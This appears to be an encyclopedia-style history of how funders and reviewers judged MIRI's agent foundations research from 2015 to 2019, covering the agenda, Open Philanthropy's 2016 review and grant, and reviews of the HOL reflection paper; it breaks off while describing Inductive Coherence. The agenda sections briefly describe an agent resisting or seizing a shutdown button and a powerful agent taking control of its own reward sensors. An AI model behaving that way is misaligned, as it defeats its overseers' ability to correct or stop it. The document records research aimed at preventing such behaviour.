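# Outside Assessments of MIRI's Agent Foundations Research, 2015–2019

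## MIRI's agent foundations programme and why outsiders found it hard to judge

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than people. From 2013 to 2018 most of its research was mathematics. Its researchers studied how an ideal agent, meaning a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, should reason and decide. They called this programme agent foundations. Its purpose was alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. Between 2015 and 2019 funders, academics and other AI safety researchers tried to judge whether the mathematics was good and whether it would help make advanced AI safe. They had to judge these separately, because a theorem can be correct, new and difficult without making AI any safer.

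### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its original aim was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. By MIRI's own account, Yudkowsky realised within about three years that such a system's goals might not match human ones, and the institute turned to that problem. Much of its work over the next decade was writing and organising. Yudkowsky's blog posts on reasoning, decision theory and AI gave rise to the community site LessWrong, and the institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit.

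Singularity University bought the Summit in December 2012, and the institute agreed to give up its name to avoid confusion between the two, as MIRI (2013) explained when it announced its new name. Most of the sale money went into a fund for researchers on "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for AI with humane values, according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013). A separate organisation took over the institute's rationality courses. In *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, MIRI (2013) announced that its remaining work, research, would now be mainly mathematical.

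MIRI had two reasons for favouring mathematical research over strategic work on AI risk. Few people could do good strategic or philosophical work, so money could not easily buy more of it. Academics also tended to ignore strategic work because it rested on assumptions they did not share, whereas a mathematician can take up a crisply stated problem without any opinion about AI risk. As evidence, MIRI cited a draft result that drew a comment from the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers within hours of going up on its blog. Later assessors kept running into a gap in this argument. A mathematician can also referee the solution without a view on AI risk, and the report will then leave out what a donor most wants to know, which is whether the result helps reduce that risk.

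MIRI was very small in 2015. Its report *An Astounding Year* (2015) put the research team at three in July, and estimated that a year earlier fewer than five people anywhere had worked full-time on alignment. By December the team had grown to six, under a new executive director, Nate Soares, and MIRI had spent about $1.65 million that year. Two established AI professors, Stuart Russell and Bart Selman, had become advisors, but the institute had no university backing. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker (since renamed Coefficient Giving) that investigated MIRI in 2016, considered it outside mainstream academia and part of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

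### The technical agenda

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explains the purpose of MIRI's mathematical work and divides the alignment problem into three parts. The first, highly reliable agent design (HRAD), is building an agent that dependably pursues whatever goal it has, even in situations its programmers never imagined. The second, error tolerance, is building an agent that lets people correct it when they have made a mistake. The third, value specification, is giving the agent goals worth pursuing.

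Soares and Fallenstein base their case for doing theory first on an analogy with chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal chess program that searches the whole tree of possible moves. The tree is far too large for any computer to search, but the description shows what a practical program's shortcuts should approximate. Without it, they argue, a programmer would have trouble justifying confidence in any chess heuristic. They wanted an equivalent for general intelligence, and they did not think testing could take its place. As a warning they cite a 2002 experiment in which a search program meant to produce an oscillator circuit used tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A much more capable system would find odder solutions, and some would appear only after it was deployed.

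Soares and Fallenstein say they chose problems that allowed some immediate progress, that few other researchers were working on, that served alignment in particular, and that people could not safely leave for AI systems to solve later.

The standard example in error tolerance is a shutdown button. The task is to specify preferences that make an agent switch off when someone presses the button, without giving it an incentive to press the button itself or to keep others from reaching it. Existing proposals only partly solved this. In value specification, the worry is that the same examples can fit more than one goal. If a system learns from scenes of happy people labelled "good", the simplest rule that fits the examples may favour human-shaped puppets with smiling faces.

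MIRI spent little time on error tolerance or value learning in 2015. Its *2015 in review* (2016) reports limited progress on error tolerance, less than the staff had expected, and describes value learning as a low priority. The main surprise was sizable progress on two HRAD topics. Soares and Fallenstein had predicted this imbalance because they thought HRAD offered the most questions that researchers could work on at the time. Outsiders therefore mostly assessed HRAD, although MIRI announced another agenda, closer to ordinary machine learning, in May 2016.

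### The four problems of highly reliable agent design

**An agent inside its world.** Solomonoff induction is an idealised prediction method that considers every computable explanation of the data so far and gives simpler ones more weight. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, is an idealised agent that predicts in this way and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Both are too demanding for any real computer, but Soares and Fallenstein's agenda criticises them for placing the agent outside its environment, where it exchanges only inputs and outputs with it. A real machine is part of what it has to predict. For example, a robot might have to forecast the temperature of a small room that its own processor heats. The harder it computes, the warmer the room gets, so a correct model of the room has to include the computation that produces the model. Soares and Fallenstein ask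 which possible worlds such an agent should consider, and what "simpler" should mean among them.

Specifying an agent's goal raises a related difficulty. AIXI's reward depends on what it observes, so a powerful agent like it could score well by seizing control of its own sensors. An agent could instead be given the goal of increasing the amount of diamond in the world, with diamond defined as an arrangement of atoms. But if the agent's best model of physics contains no atoms as such, there has to be some way to identify what in the model corresponds to them.

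**Decision theory.** In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When a program plays against an exact copy of itself, standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed, since neither player can physically affect the other, and recommends defection. But identical programs must make the same move, so they either both cooperate or both defect, and both do better by cooperating. A theory based on this argument has to specify what would happen if a deterministic program produced an output that it does not in fact produce, and which other programs would change along with it. Soares and Fallenstein ask about harder cases than an identical copy, in which the opponent runs the same algorithm in another programming language or matches the agent's choice only 98% of the time.

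**Logical uncertainty** is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but take too much computation to work out. For example, the definition of π determines its decimal digit at position 10^100. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of their knowledge, so anyone who knows the definition must give the true digit probability 1 and the other nine probability 0. But nobody can do the calculation, so the sensible probability for each digit is about 1/10.

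MIRI's review of 2015 gives two requirements that together lead to a probability of 1/10 for each candidate digit. First, probabilities should respect known logical relations. Exactly one of the ten digits must be right, so their probabilities sum to 1. Second, probabilities should follow observed patterns. Each numeral turns up about equally often in the digits computed so far, and a good reasoner should come to expect the same further out, even without a proof that the pattern continues. By early 2016 MIRI's researchers had one algorithm that met the first requirement and another that met the second, but the two seemed incompatible.

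**Reasoning about similar or stronger agents.** Reflective reasoning is when a system reasons about itself or systems like it. The agenda's main case is a program that designs a smarter successor and must check a proof that the successor is safe before switching it on. The program needs a general guarantee because it cannot go through everything the successor will do. If it could, the successor would not be any smarter.

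Suppose both programs prove things in the same formal system, T, and the successor acts only when it has proved in T that an action is safe. The parent must then prove in T that whatever T proves about safety is true. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem suggests that this will be difficult, because a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem shows that, for any statement P, if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T already proves P. The parent can therefore obtain its guarantee only for statements that it could have proved directly, which defeats the purpose of having a successor. Adding the guarantee to T for every statement would not help, because the guarantee would then cover "0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem T would prove that 0 = 1.

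The parent could reason in a stronger system than its successor, but then each generation would have a weaker system than the one before. MIRI called the whole difficulty the Löbian obstacle. Soares and Fallenstein grant that the obstacle might be an artefact of the model, since practical systems will not act on formal proofs. But they report that many of the same problems reappear in early attempts to replace proof with probability.

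### What made the work hard to judge

The research would not produce a device that anyone could test. Soares and Fallenstein expected a finished theory to be too idealised to implement directly, and useful mainly as a guide for designing and judging practical methods. They assumed that smarter-than-human AI was probably decades away. A donor in 2015 had no experiment to look at, and no prospect of one soon. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that work begun so early might turn out to be irrelevant, and that decision theory and logical uncertainty can look like general AI theory with no special bearing on alignment.

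Peer review usually fills some of this gap, but MIRI had little of it. The publications in its 2015 review are mostly its own technical reports, preprints and workshop papers, with a few conference papers. The most prestigious venue was the 2016 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, which accepted two papers. MIRI rated this as moderate progress towards its goal of publishing in elite venues. Much of the work appeared only in some of the 139 posts that MIRI's researchers and collaborators made on their own web forum that year, and the decision theory that MIRI favoured was still unpublished.

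Open Philanthropy also found relatively few people who clearly had the background to evaluate the work, because it often fell outside any academic subfield. The four HRAD topics show why. A logician knows Löb's theorem and a philosopher knows the prisoner's dilemma, but neither has a professional reason to know whether progress on them would make an AI system safer. People who had thought about that question tended to know MIRI personally. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) discloses that MIRI's previous executive director by then worked for GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, and that Soares shared a house with two GiveWell analysts.

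### Two earlier verdicts

GiveWell had already tried to judge the organisation in May 2012, when its co-executive director, Holden Karnofsky, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* on LessWrong to explain why GiveWell would not recommend it. Karnofsky thought that switching on a supposedly Friendly AI would more likely than not end in catastrophe, even if a hundred experts had checked the argument for its safety, because it would mean risking so much on an untested theory. He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, a "tool" that takes no actions of its own. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides what to do with it. A very capable system might work the same way. Finally, he thought the institute's picture of the future was so specific that its theories would probably never apply.

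The rest of the critique concerned competence. Karnofsky saw few impressive endorsements, few publications for the number of staff, and a reluctance to attempt anything that would objectively test the institute's abilities. He concluded that withholding money would probably serve the institute's mission better than giving it. Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director at the time, read a draft and largely agreed. He wrote that the complaints were either correct or mistaken in ways the institute had never clearly explained in print.

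Some of this soon went out of date, since the institute changed its name, its activities and much of its management, and in 2012 there was no technical agenda to review. The weight Karnofsky had put on absent endorsements remained an issue for longer. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled that he had felt unqualified to judge the ideas and had taken the experts' silence to mean that they knew of strong counterarguments. Conversations with AI researchers, and the reception of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, persuaded him that most of them had never considered the matter. He now believed that no academic field held the relevant expertise. This removed one reason for dismissing MIRI but gave no reason to think its mathematics useful. It also meant that a funder had no obvious body of experts to consult.

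The other early verdict was favourable. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit, held a conference in Puerto Rico for leading AI academics, company researchers and groups such as MIRI. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and it invited proposals. Open Philanthropy, which added $1,186,000, called this the field's first formal request for proposals, so MIRI had not had a chance to compete with university groups for AI safety money before. The institute funded 37 projects from nearly 300 applicants. Its *2015 Annual Report* (2016) puts the total requested at $105 million and the total awarded at $7.1 million.

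MIRI's share was $299,310, according to its *Grants and fundraisers* (2015). Of this, $250,000 over three years was for the technical agenda, and $49,310 went to AI Impacts, a forecasting project that MIRI supported. The $250,000 grant was somewhat above the competition's average award of about $190,000. Its page on the Future of Life Institute's website, *Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests*, outlines plans for simplified models of agents that accept correction, and for work on agents inside their environments and on cooperation between agents.

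The award is modest evidence about the merits of agent foundations. The panel was choosing among plans, and MIRI's gave a prominent place to correctable agents, an area where MIRI later made less progress than it had hoped. Open Philanthropy, whose representatives attended the panel's final meeting, thought it was too early to be confident about which research directions would matter and was pleased to see a wide range. A panel with that outlook could back MIRI as one of 37 approaches without deciding whether HRAD was the right one.

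In the summer of 2015, MIRI set a goal of getting public feedback from independent researchers on its agenda and early results. In July 2016 it reported that an external review was under way.

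## Open Philanthropy's 2016 investigation and its $500,000 grant

In 2016 Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research to decide how much money, if any, to give MIRI. Open Philanthropy concluded that agent foundations had made limited progress and probably had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research it might support. It still gave MIRI $500,000. Open Philanthropy knew that other donors also found MIRI hard to assess, so it explained the decision at unusual length. The judgements came mainly from three staff members: Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation; Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk; and Holden Karnofsky, the executive director.

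### How the review worked

By Open Philanthropy's account, MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy:

1. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, came out in the proceedings of a 2015 conference on theorem proving. HOL is a formal logic that proof-checking software uses, and the paper describes a way for it to reason, within limits, about its own proofs.
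2. *Optimal Predictors*, by Vanessa Kosoy, was an unpublished draft about good estimates of quantities that are hard to compute.
3. *Inductive Coherence*, by Scott Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Abram Demski and Nate Soares, was a 2016 preprint. Its algorithm assigns probabilities that respect known logical relations.
4. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor, was also a 2016 preprint. Its algorithm learns from observed patterns even when the answers arrive very late.
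5. Logical induction was a new result that MIRI had not yet written up and presented in person.

All five items came from highly reliable agent design. The HOL paper is about reflective reasoning and the other four are about logical uncertainty, so the sample contained nothing on decision theory, correctable agents or value specification.

Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff. A large grant would have paid for more researchers, and Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether a new recruit was likely to contribute something valuable. It also wanted to avoid older work that Paul Christiano, one of its technical advisors, might have helped with.

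This may have kept a stronger MIRI paper out of the review. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares 2016) reproduces an email in which Soares told Beckstead that he counted *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* as one result. His fifth choice was a paper on the "grain of truth" problem, the problem of whether agents that learn about one another can all start out giving some probability to what the others will really do. He expected reviewers to find it more impressive than the HOL paper or *Optimal Predictors*. Open Philanthropy did not review it, possibly because Christiano had co-written a closely related paper in 2015.

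Four technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and eight outside reviewers read the work. The advisors were Christiano (then at the University of California, Berkeley), Jacob Steinhardt (Stanford), Christopher Olah (Google Brain) and Dario Amodei (OpenAI). Two of them reviewed each of the four written items in detail. The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and one graduate student. *Optimal Predictors* and the two preprints each had two outside reviewers. The HOL paper had only one, because Open Philanthropy struggled to find anyone with the right background. That makes seven outside reviews, and Open Philanthropy did not explain what the eighth reviewer did.

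The external reviewers and the technical advisors answered different questions. In an email that Soares also reproduces, Beckstead said the external reviewers would assess whether the arguments were reasonable, how new the results were and how hard they were to get. They would also assess the results' significance for understanding how to reason when one cannot deduce everything, but Beckstead specifically excluded their significance for reducing AI risk. The technical advisors had to estimate how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda, leaving aside whether the agenda was any good, and then how much it would help with AI risk to have more results of this kind. The forms in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) show the same division.

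The professors' reviews are therefore evidence about the quality of the mathematics, while the four advisors and Open Philanthropy's staff judged its usefulness for safety. Few people were better placed to compare research directions, but the advisors were not neutral. All four had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that proposed safety research on machine-learning systems, so they were comparing MIRI's direction with one they had chosen. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) described Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt as close friends, relatively junior, and not a representative sample of researchers. He saw a risk in relying on them too heavily, though he also considered all three to be at the cutting edge of the field. He was writing about forecasts of AI progress, but the same caution applies to their view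 of MIRI.

Logical induction had no external review because, when Open Philanthropy was commissioning reviewers, there was no paper to send them and MIRI had asked it to keep the result confidential. Dewey and Christiano saw a presentation and wrote their own reviews.

Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it might make advanced AI safer, and talked with MIRI's staff many times. After all the reviews were in, he, Beckstead, Karnofsky and the technical advisors spent a day discussing the quality and relevance of the research. Beckstead separately asked MIRI about its management, staffing and budget.

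MIRI had warned in advance that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers probably would not be impressed without much longer discussions than they had time for. If so, lukewarm reviews were weak evidence against the research. Open Philanthropy published the warning but saw no compelling alternative to the reviews beyond the long conversations it was already having with MIRI and other safety researchers.

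### The two findings

**Progress.** Overall, the advisors and external reviewers considered the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The HOL paper was an exception. Its external reviewer thought it was technically impressive and that relatively few computer scientists could have done it. *Optimal Predictors* drew "very mixed" reviews.

Open Philanthropy also asked its advisors how much work the items represented in total. It summarised their discussion by comparing the output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors thought a student with a supervisor would get substantially more done in the same time.

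This comparison covers only the work under review, which was part of MIRI's output over those 18 months. It probably reflects the four written items more than logical induction, which Christiano was the only advisor to have reviewed. It was still a poor result for MIRI, because the written items had seven authors in total and MIRI had put them forward as some of its best recent work, even if the preference for newer staff had narrowed the choice.

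The advisors generally did not believe that solving the problems in the agenda would be crucial for reducing AI risk. Some thought solutions could be useful but would be hard to reach.

The advisors agreed most strongly that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Deep learning means training large neural networks on data, and Open Philanthropy uses "transformative AI" for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy did not explain the advisors' reasoning, but part of it may have been that MIRI was planning for AI that was still decades away. If advanced systems came early, from methods already in use, a theory would have little time to mature and influence them.

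How much this agreement mattered in 2016 depended on how likely the scenario was. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years, by deep learning or any other route, at 10% or more. His actual estimate could have been much higher. But a donor who expected a longer wait could accept everything the advisors said about early deep-learning systems and still see a use for agent foundations. The case against MIRI in those slower scenarios rested on the advisors' more general doubts, about which they agreed less.

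Open Philanthropy called its verdict on relevance "particularly tentative" and was not confident that it fully understood the research. Some advisors thought that versions of MIRI's direction could be significantly valuable if pursued effectively. Open Philanthropy was also comparing MIRI's agenda with other research it might fund, so the agenda could rank lower and still have some value.

Christiano had been thinking about these subjects for longer than the other advisors, and he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy thought this might be because he understood the alignment problem more deeply and could see better how the research might help. Another possible reason is that he had worked with MIRI's researchers, and people tend to think well of problems they have chosen to work on. Either way, his optimism gave Open Philanthropy a reason to doubt its overall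 verdict, because he had the most relevant experience of the advisors.

Donors could not check much of this themselves. Open Philanthropy published anonymous reviews of the HOL paper and the two preprints, but it left out its detailed reasoning about the agenda and promised to write more later. Dewey published his own reasons in 2017.

### Why Open Philanthropy gave money anyway

Open Philanthropy's first reason for the grant was that its assessment of MIRI's research might be wrong. MIRI had worked on AI risk for many years when few others did, and hardly anyone was clearly qualified to assess the results. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky said he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about the relevant issues than Nick Bostrom or MIRI's own staff, which meant that the best-informed people were largely those whose work was under review.

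If the research was better than it looked, funding it could be very valuable, because traditional funders were less likely to support it than most other safety research. The argument depended on the importance of the cause, and Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes AI as one of the most unpredictable and potentially world-changing areas of science. Few people were working full-time on its risks, so even a modest chance of a major contribution could justify a grant.

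Karnofsky had also become more willing to bet on work with little feedback, of which MIRI's research was an extreme case. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled that he used to be very sceptical of projects in which people could not try something, see how it went and adjust. He still preferred projects in which they could, but after studying the history of philanthropy, he thought that people sometimes achieved a great deal mainly by reasoning about a problem, with little feedback.

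The second reason was that MIRI added people and ideas to the field. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI increased the number of technical researchers who thought carefully about AI safety, and did not think it was generally taking them from places where they would do more good, such as the top AI laboratories. MIRI also thought catastrophic accidents more likely than other safety researchers did, and expected robust, general safety measures to be hard to devise. Open Philanthropy wanted some people in the field to concentrate on how standard approaches could fail, and thought MIRI might be especially good at this. MIRI could be useful as a critic even if its own agent foundations theory failed.

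The third reason was MIRI's past contributions. Open Philanthropy knew that MIRI had written publicly and in detail about the alignment problem as early as 2001, when very few others gave it much attention. MIRI had also inspired or helped other researchers, and had given substantial early support to the Center for Applied Rationality and SPARC, both of which Open Philanthropy later funded. The advisors and decision-makers broadly agreed that MIRI deserved some money for its early work on alignment. This record was also relevant to MIRI's future, since an organisation that had done unexpected good before might do so again.

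Part of the grant also compensated MIRI for taking part in the review. GiveWell sometimes made "participation grants" to charities for time spent on evaluations. MIRI's senior staff had put in several times as much effort as recipients usually did, and Open Philanthropy expected to ask for more of their time. Open Philanthropy said that this alone would not justify $500,000.

### The machine-learning agenda

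Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI's research might improve. The research programme was still young, most of the researchers were fairly new, and MIRI had just started a second programme.

MIRI (2016) announced that programme in May. Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, half of the research team, planned to spend most of their time on it for at least a year. It started from the premise that future general-purpose AI might have a lot in common with present-day machine learning, as Taylor put it in the talk on which MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) is based.

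*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) sets out eight research areas and two main obstacles. The first is choosing the right objective function, the formula that scores how well a system is doing. The second is keeping the system from doing harm when that formula does not quite match what its designers want. For example, one question in MIRI's *New paper* (2016) is what kind of objective would discourage a system from having too large an effect on the world.

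Most of this work fell under error tolerance and value specification, which MIRI had largely neglected in 2015. In its August 2016 strategy update, MIRI (2016) made both much higher priorities. It expected only "modest progress" from the five researchers it named for this work, and said the programme was too new to predict any breakthroughs. It kept six others on its older problems, where it expected advances as important as those of 2015.

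The new agenda was closer to the technical advisors' own interests, and Open Philanthropy thought it might rate the resulting research more highly than agent foundations. But very little of that research existed yet, so Open Philanthropy did not review the agenda thoroughly. It also thought MIRI might have less to offer where its work overlapped with standard machine learning, because MIRI's advantage was that it worked on problems few others had considered.

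### Choosing the sum

MIRI's budget was about $2 million a year, and it had $2.4 million to $2.6 million in reserve. Soares told Open Philanthropy that with a budget of $3 million to $4 million and two years of reserves, he would not spend more time on fundraising. That budget would pay for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers, and staff for operations, fundraising and security. MIRI wanted to put anything beyond that into prizes for solving open problems in AI safety, up to about $5 million.

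Open Philanthropy considered funding the fastest growth MIRI could manage, at about $1.5 million a year, probably for two years. This would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers and raised its budget to about $3.5 million, in the middle of the range Soares had given. Open Philanthropy rejected this option mainly because of its reservations about agent foundations.

Open Philanthropy thought it could justify any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and found the choice difficult. It settled on $500,000, a third of that maximum and about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. MIRI expected revenue of $1.6 million to $2 million for 2016 without the grant, so the grant would raise that revenue by between a quarter and a third.

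Open Philanthropy chose $500,000 partly to show that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not endorse it enough to meet all its funding needs. The sum was similar to what it expected to recommend for higher-end academic researchers in AI safety, though not for the very best. It said that MIRI's research alone did not merit that comparison, and that part of the value came from MIRI's other contributions. Open Philanthropy therefore thought less of the mathematics than the size of the grant suggests. When it renewed the grant in 2017, it said it had also worried that a larger sum would look like a stronger endorsement than it intended, because it had made few other grants in the field when it made the first one.

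Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) dates the grant to August 2016 and lists its purpose as general support. Good Ventures is the foundation that ran Open Philanthropy jointly with GiveWell. Because the grant was for general support, MIRI could spend the money as it saw fit, including on the research that Open Philanthropy doubted.

### Reservations and conditions for renewal

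Open Philanthropy's main reservation was about MIRI's research, which was the organization's core work. Despite a great deal of effort, Open Philanthropy was not convinced that the research was valuable.

Open Philanthropy also criticised MIRI for often communicating in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways" and for unprofessional behaviour by some staff. It believed that this had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or unwilling to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. This partly offset the credit it gave MIRI for publicising the problem early, because the same publicity had put off some of the people best able to help. Open Philanthropy gave no examples, so outsiders could not judge how serious the damage was.

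Finally, MIRI had little contact with mainstream academia, and Taylor, a recent recruit, was the only member of staff with much hands-on experience of machine learning. Open Philanthropy saw this as a weakness in the research because it believed safety research was likely to work best in close contact with the most advanced machine learning. It described this belief as an intuition, but much of its disagreement with MIRI depended on it. Someone who shared MIRI's view would see its distance from machine learning as partly a result of deliberately working on what others neglected.

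Open Philanthropy said there was a strong chance that it would renew the grant after a year. It thought its main questions would take longer than that to answer, and regular support would help MIRI plan. It expected to reassess MIRI in more depth after two years. To renew at that point, it would probably need at least one of the following:

- a stronger case for the relevance of agent foundations, in a form that was easier to evaluate
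- impressive results from the machine-learning agenda
- some new benefit of another kind

Open Philanthropy asked for a case that was easier to evaluate, which left MIRI to do much of the work of explaining its research. Technical progress that only MIRI's own researchers could appreciate would not meet the first condition. Open Philanthropy also said it would probably increase its support if a good argument emerged for the relevance and technical quality of the existing research. It made a much larger grant in 2017, before the two years were up.

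### MIRI's response

MIRI announced the award on 6 September 2016 as its largest grant to date and its second-largest contribution of any kind. Together with a recent $300,000 donation from Blake Borgeson, the grant would help MIRI double its research team again if other donors kept giving as they had the year before.

MIRI told its supporters that the grant was not a full endorsement and that the reviews were "generally negative", and it linked to the reviews. It considered the reviewers' criticisms reasonable, in that it either agreed with them or thought a longer conversation would be needed to settle the matter.

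MIRI was more confident than the reviewers that the two preprints had been important steps. *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* had led directly to logical induction, which MIRI considered a more significant result. MIRI suggested that if the reviewers had not seen this, either it had explained the papers badly or their importance was hard to see from the papers alone. The second possibility was also a criticism of the review's design, since reviewers who read papers one at a time could easily miss what two of them made possible together. But MIRI's defence depended on a result it had not yet published, and Open Philanthropy remained substantially uncertain about logical induction until it could study a written version.

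## The anonymous reviews of three papers and MIRI's replies

Open Philanthropy published nine anonymous reviews, which let donors read some of the evidence behind its verdict. Outside computer scientists wrote five and the technical advisors wrote four. Two of the advisors' reviews cover the HOL paper, one covers *Inductive Coherence*, and one covers *Asymptotic Convergence*.

Soares replied in September 2016 with 24 numbered comments. Before the papers went out, he had given Beckstead probabilities for how reviewers would receive each one. He attached these to his reply, along with a note by Yudkowsky on why valuable safety research might not impress a reviewer.

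### The HOL paper

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) used HOL4, a theorem prover (a program that checks mathematical proofs), to establish statements of the form "if φ is provable, then φ". Here "provable" means provable in a copy of HOL that they built inside HOL itself. Logicians call this a reflection principle.

Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with a new version. If the replacement mechanism always stays the same, the designers only have to show once that its proofs can be trusted. If a new version may change the mechanism too, each version has to rely on proofs about a successor that will in turn rely on proofs about its own successor. This is the Löbian obstacle from MIRI's agenda, presented as a software problem.

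Kumar, Arthan and colleagues had already proved in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* that whatever the inner copy of HOL proves is true in every model of it. A model is a collection of mathematical objects that satisfies the axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software that builds one particular model, in which each inner statement means the same as its outer counterpart. So if the inner copy proves φ, then φ is true in that model and therefore outside it as well.

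By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, HOL cannot prove that such a model exists, because doing so would prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore had to additionally assume a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations of set theory. If the inner proof also relies on one of these cardinals, the outer system must assume two. In general, assuming n + 1 of them, each larger than the last, justifies trusting proofs that assume n.

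The result is a tower of systems in which each level trusts the one below. With the tower alone, each generation must reason from weaker assumptions than its parent, a defect that MIRI already knew about. Fallenstein and Kumar avoid this with a technique called model polymorphism. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. The system installs v only if there is a proof that, for every t, the existence of t nested cardinals implies Safe(t, v). By reflection, this proof guarantees Safe(t, v) on the assumption that t + 1 nested cardinals exist. Because installing v is itself an update, the same assumption covers t + 1 updates for the current version, so every generation can use the same rule. The designers still have to assume that such nested cardinals exist in every finite number, which follows from a stronger axiom that set theorists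 often use.

The outside reviewer called the results "an important milestone" towards analysing systems that have some understanding of themselves. As far as the reviewer knew, nobody had previously built a general-purpose prover that supported a tower of any chosen height. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, because it required advanced skills in both metamathematics and software engineering. One of them could probably finish the programming in well under a year. The main difficulties were having the right training and planning the design.

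The same reviewer pointed out two omissions. Fallenstein and Kumar had not used their method to verify an actual self-updating program, so it might fail at scale in ways that were hard to predict. They also did not seem to have built a working proof checker inside HOL, which a self-updating program would need to check the proof that came with a new version. Kumar and colleagues had produced part of what was needed, a verified version of a HOL prover's core in another programming language, but Fallenstein and Kumar had not connected it to the reflection principle. The reviewer advised them to build their next project around one real system whose benefits a software developer could see without knowing about theorem provers.

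Soares agreed with all of this. In 2015 MIRI had announced that the next step would be toy agents that reason by model polymorphism inside HOL. Soares now reported that progress was slow because HOL itself needed development. This partly supported MIRI's reason for doing the work. Fallenstein had worried that people who studied only the theory would misjudge where the engineering difficulties lay, and the project did run into difficulties that the theory had not suggested.

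Both advisors who reviewed the paper said they were not well qualified to judge its technical merit, and their doubts were about its usefulness. One of them agreed with an essay by Christiano on self-improving AI. This advisor thought that a system could trust its own reasoning as people do, based on evidence of its past reliability, and that proofs about proofs would then cause it no trouble. The advisor also expected practical AI to be trained to reason well, so its reliability would be an empirical question. The advisor still considered the paper a meaningful step and rated it "fairly typical" of AI safety research, about as promising as other proposals. The advisor found its assumptions about future AI somewhat less plausible than most, but thought that if they held, the case for its relevance was much stronger than most.

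The other advisor thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but still rated it less promising than usual. They expected AI systems to reason by rules of thumb and to use logic only when it helped. They thought that if AI did reason by proof, it would probably arrive later, which made the problem less urgent, and that there would be easier ways around the obstacle. For example, designers could add enough extra axioms to cover a fixed number of generations, or let a system improve only certain parts of itself.

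Soares replied that MIRI had tried the modular approach and found that it did not help. A fixed number of generations would work, but he said MIRI wanted to know why the best existing models of reasoning broke down when applied to themselves, not to get a particular proof-based agent running. He agreed that practical AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, but said MIRI used logic because it was the simplest formal setting for studying a reasoner that cannot work out everything its knowledge implies. He argued that if a rule of thumb approximates a method that would fail, it will probably fail too.

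This reply is a better argument for studying self-reference in general than for studying it through formal proof. The advisor's example of human self-trust suggests that the problem might disappear if a reasoner used probabilities, and Soares agreed that this was likely. He saw MIRI's task as turning that intuition into a theory. A review of a single paper could not settle what he saw as the real disagreement: how hard it would be to align advanced AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

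### *Inductive Coherence*

An assignment of probabilities to mathematical statements is coherent if it gives every theorem probability 1 and, whenever two statements A and B exclude each other, gives "A or B" the sum of their probabilities. The output of any computation that finishes is provable in ordinary arithmetic, so a coherent assignment leaves no uncertainty about it. It is also impossible for a program to compute a coherent assignment.

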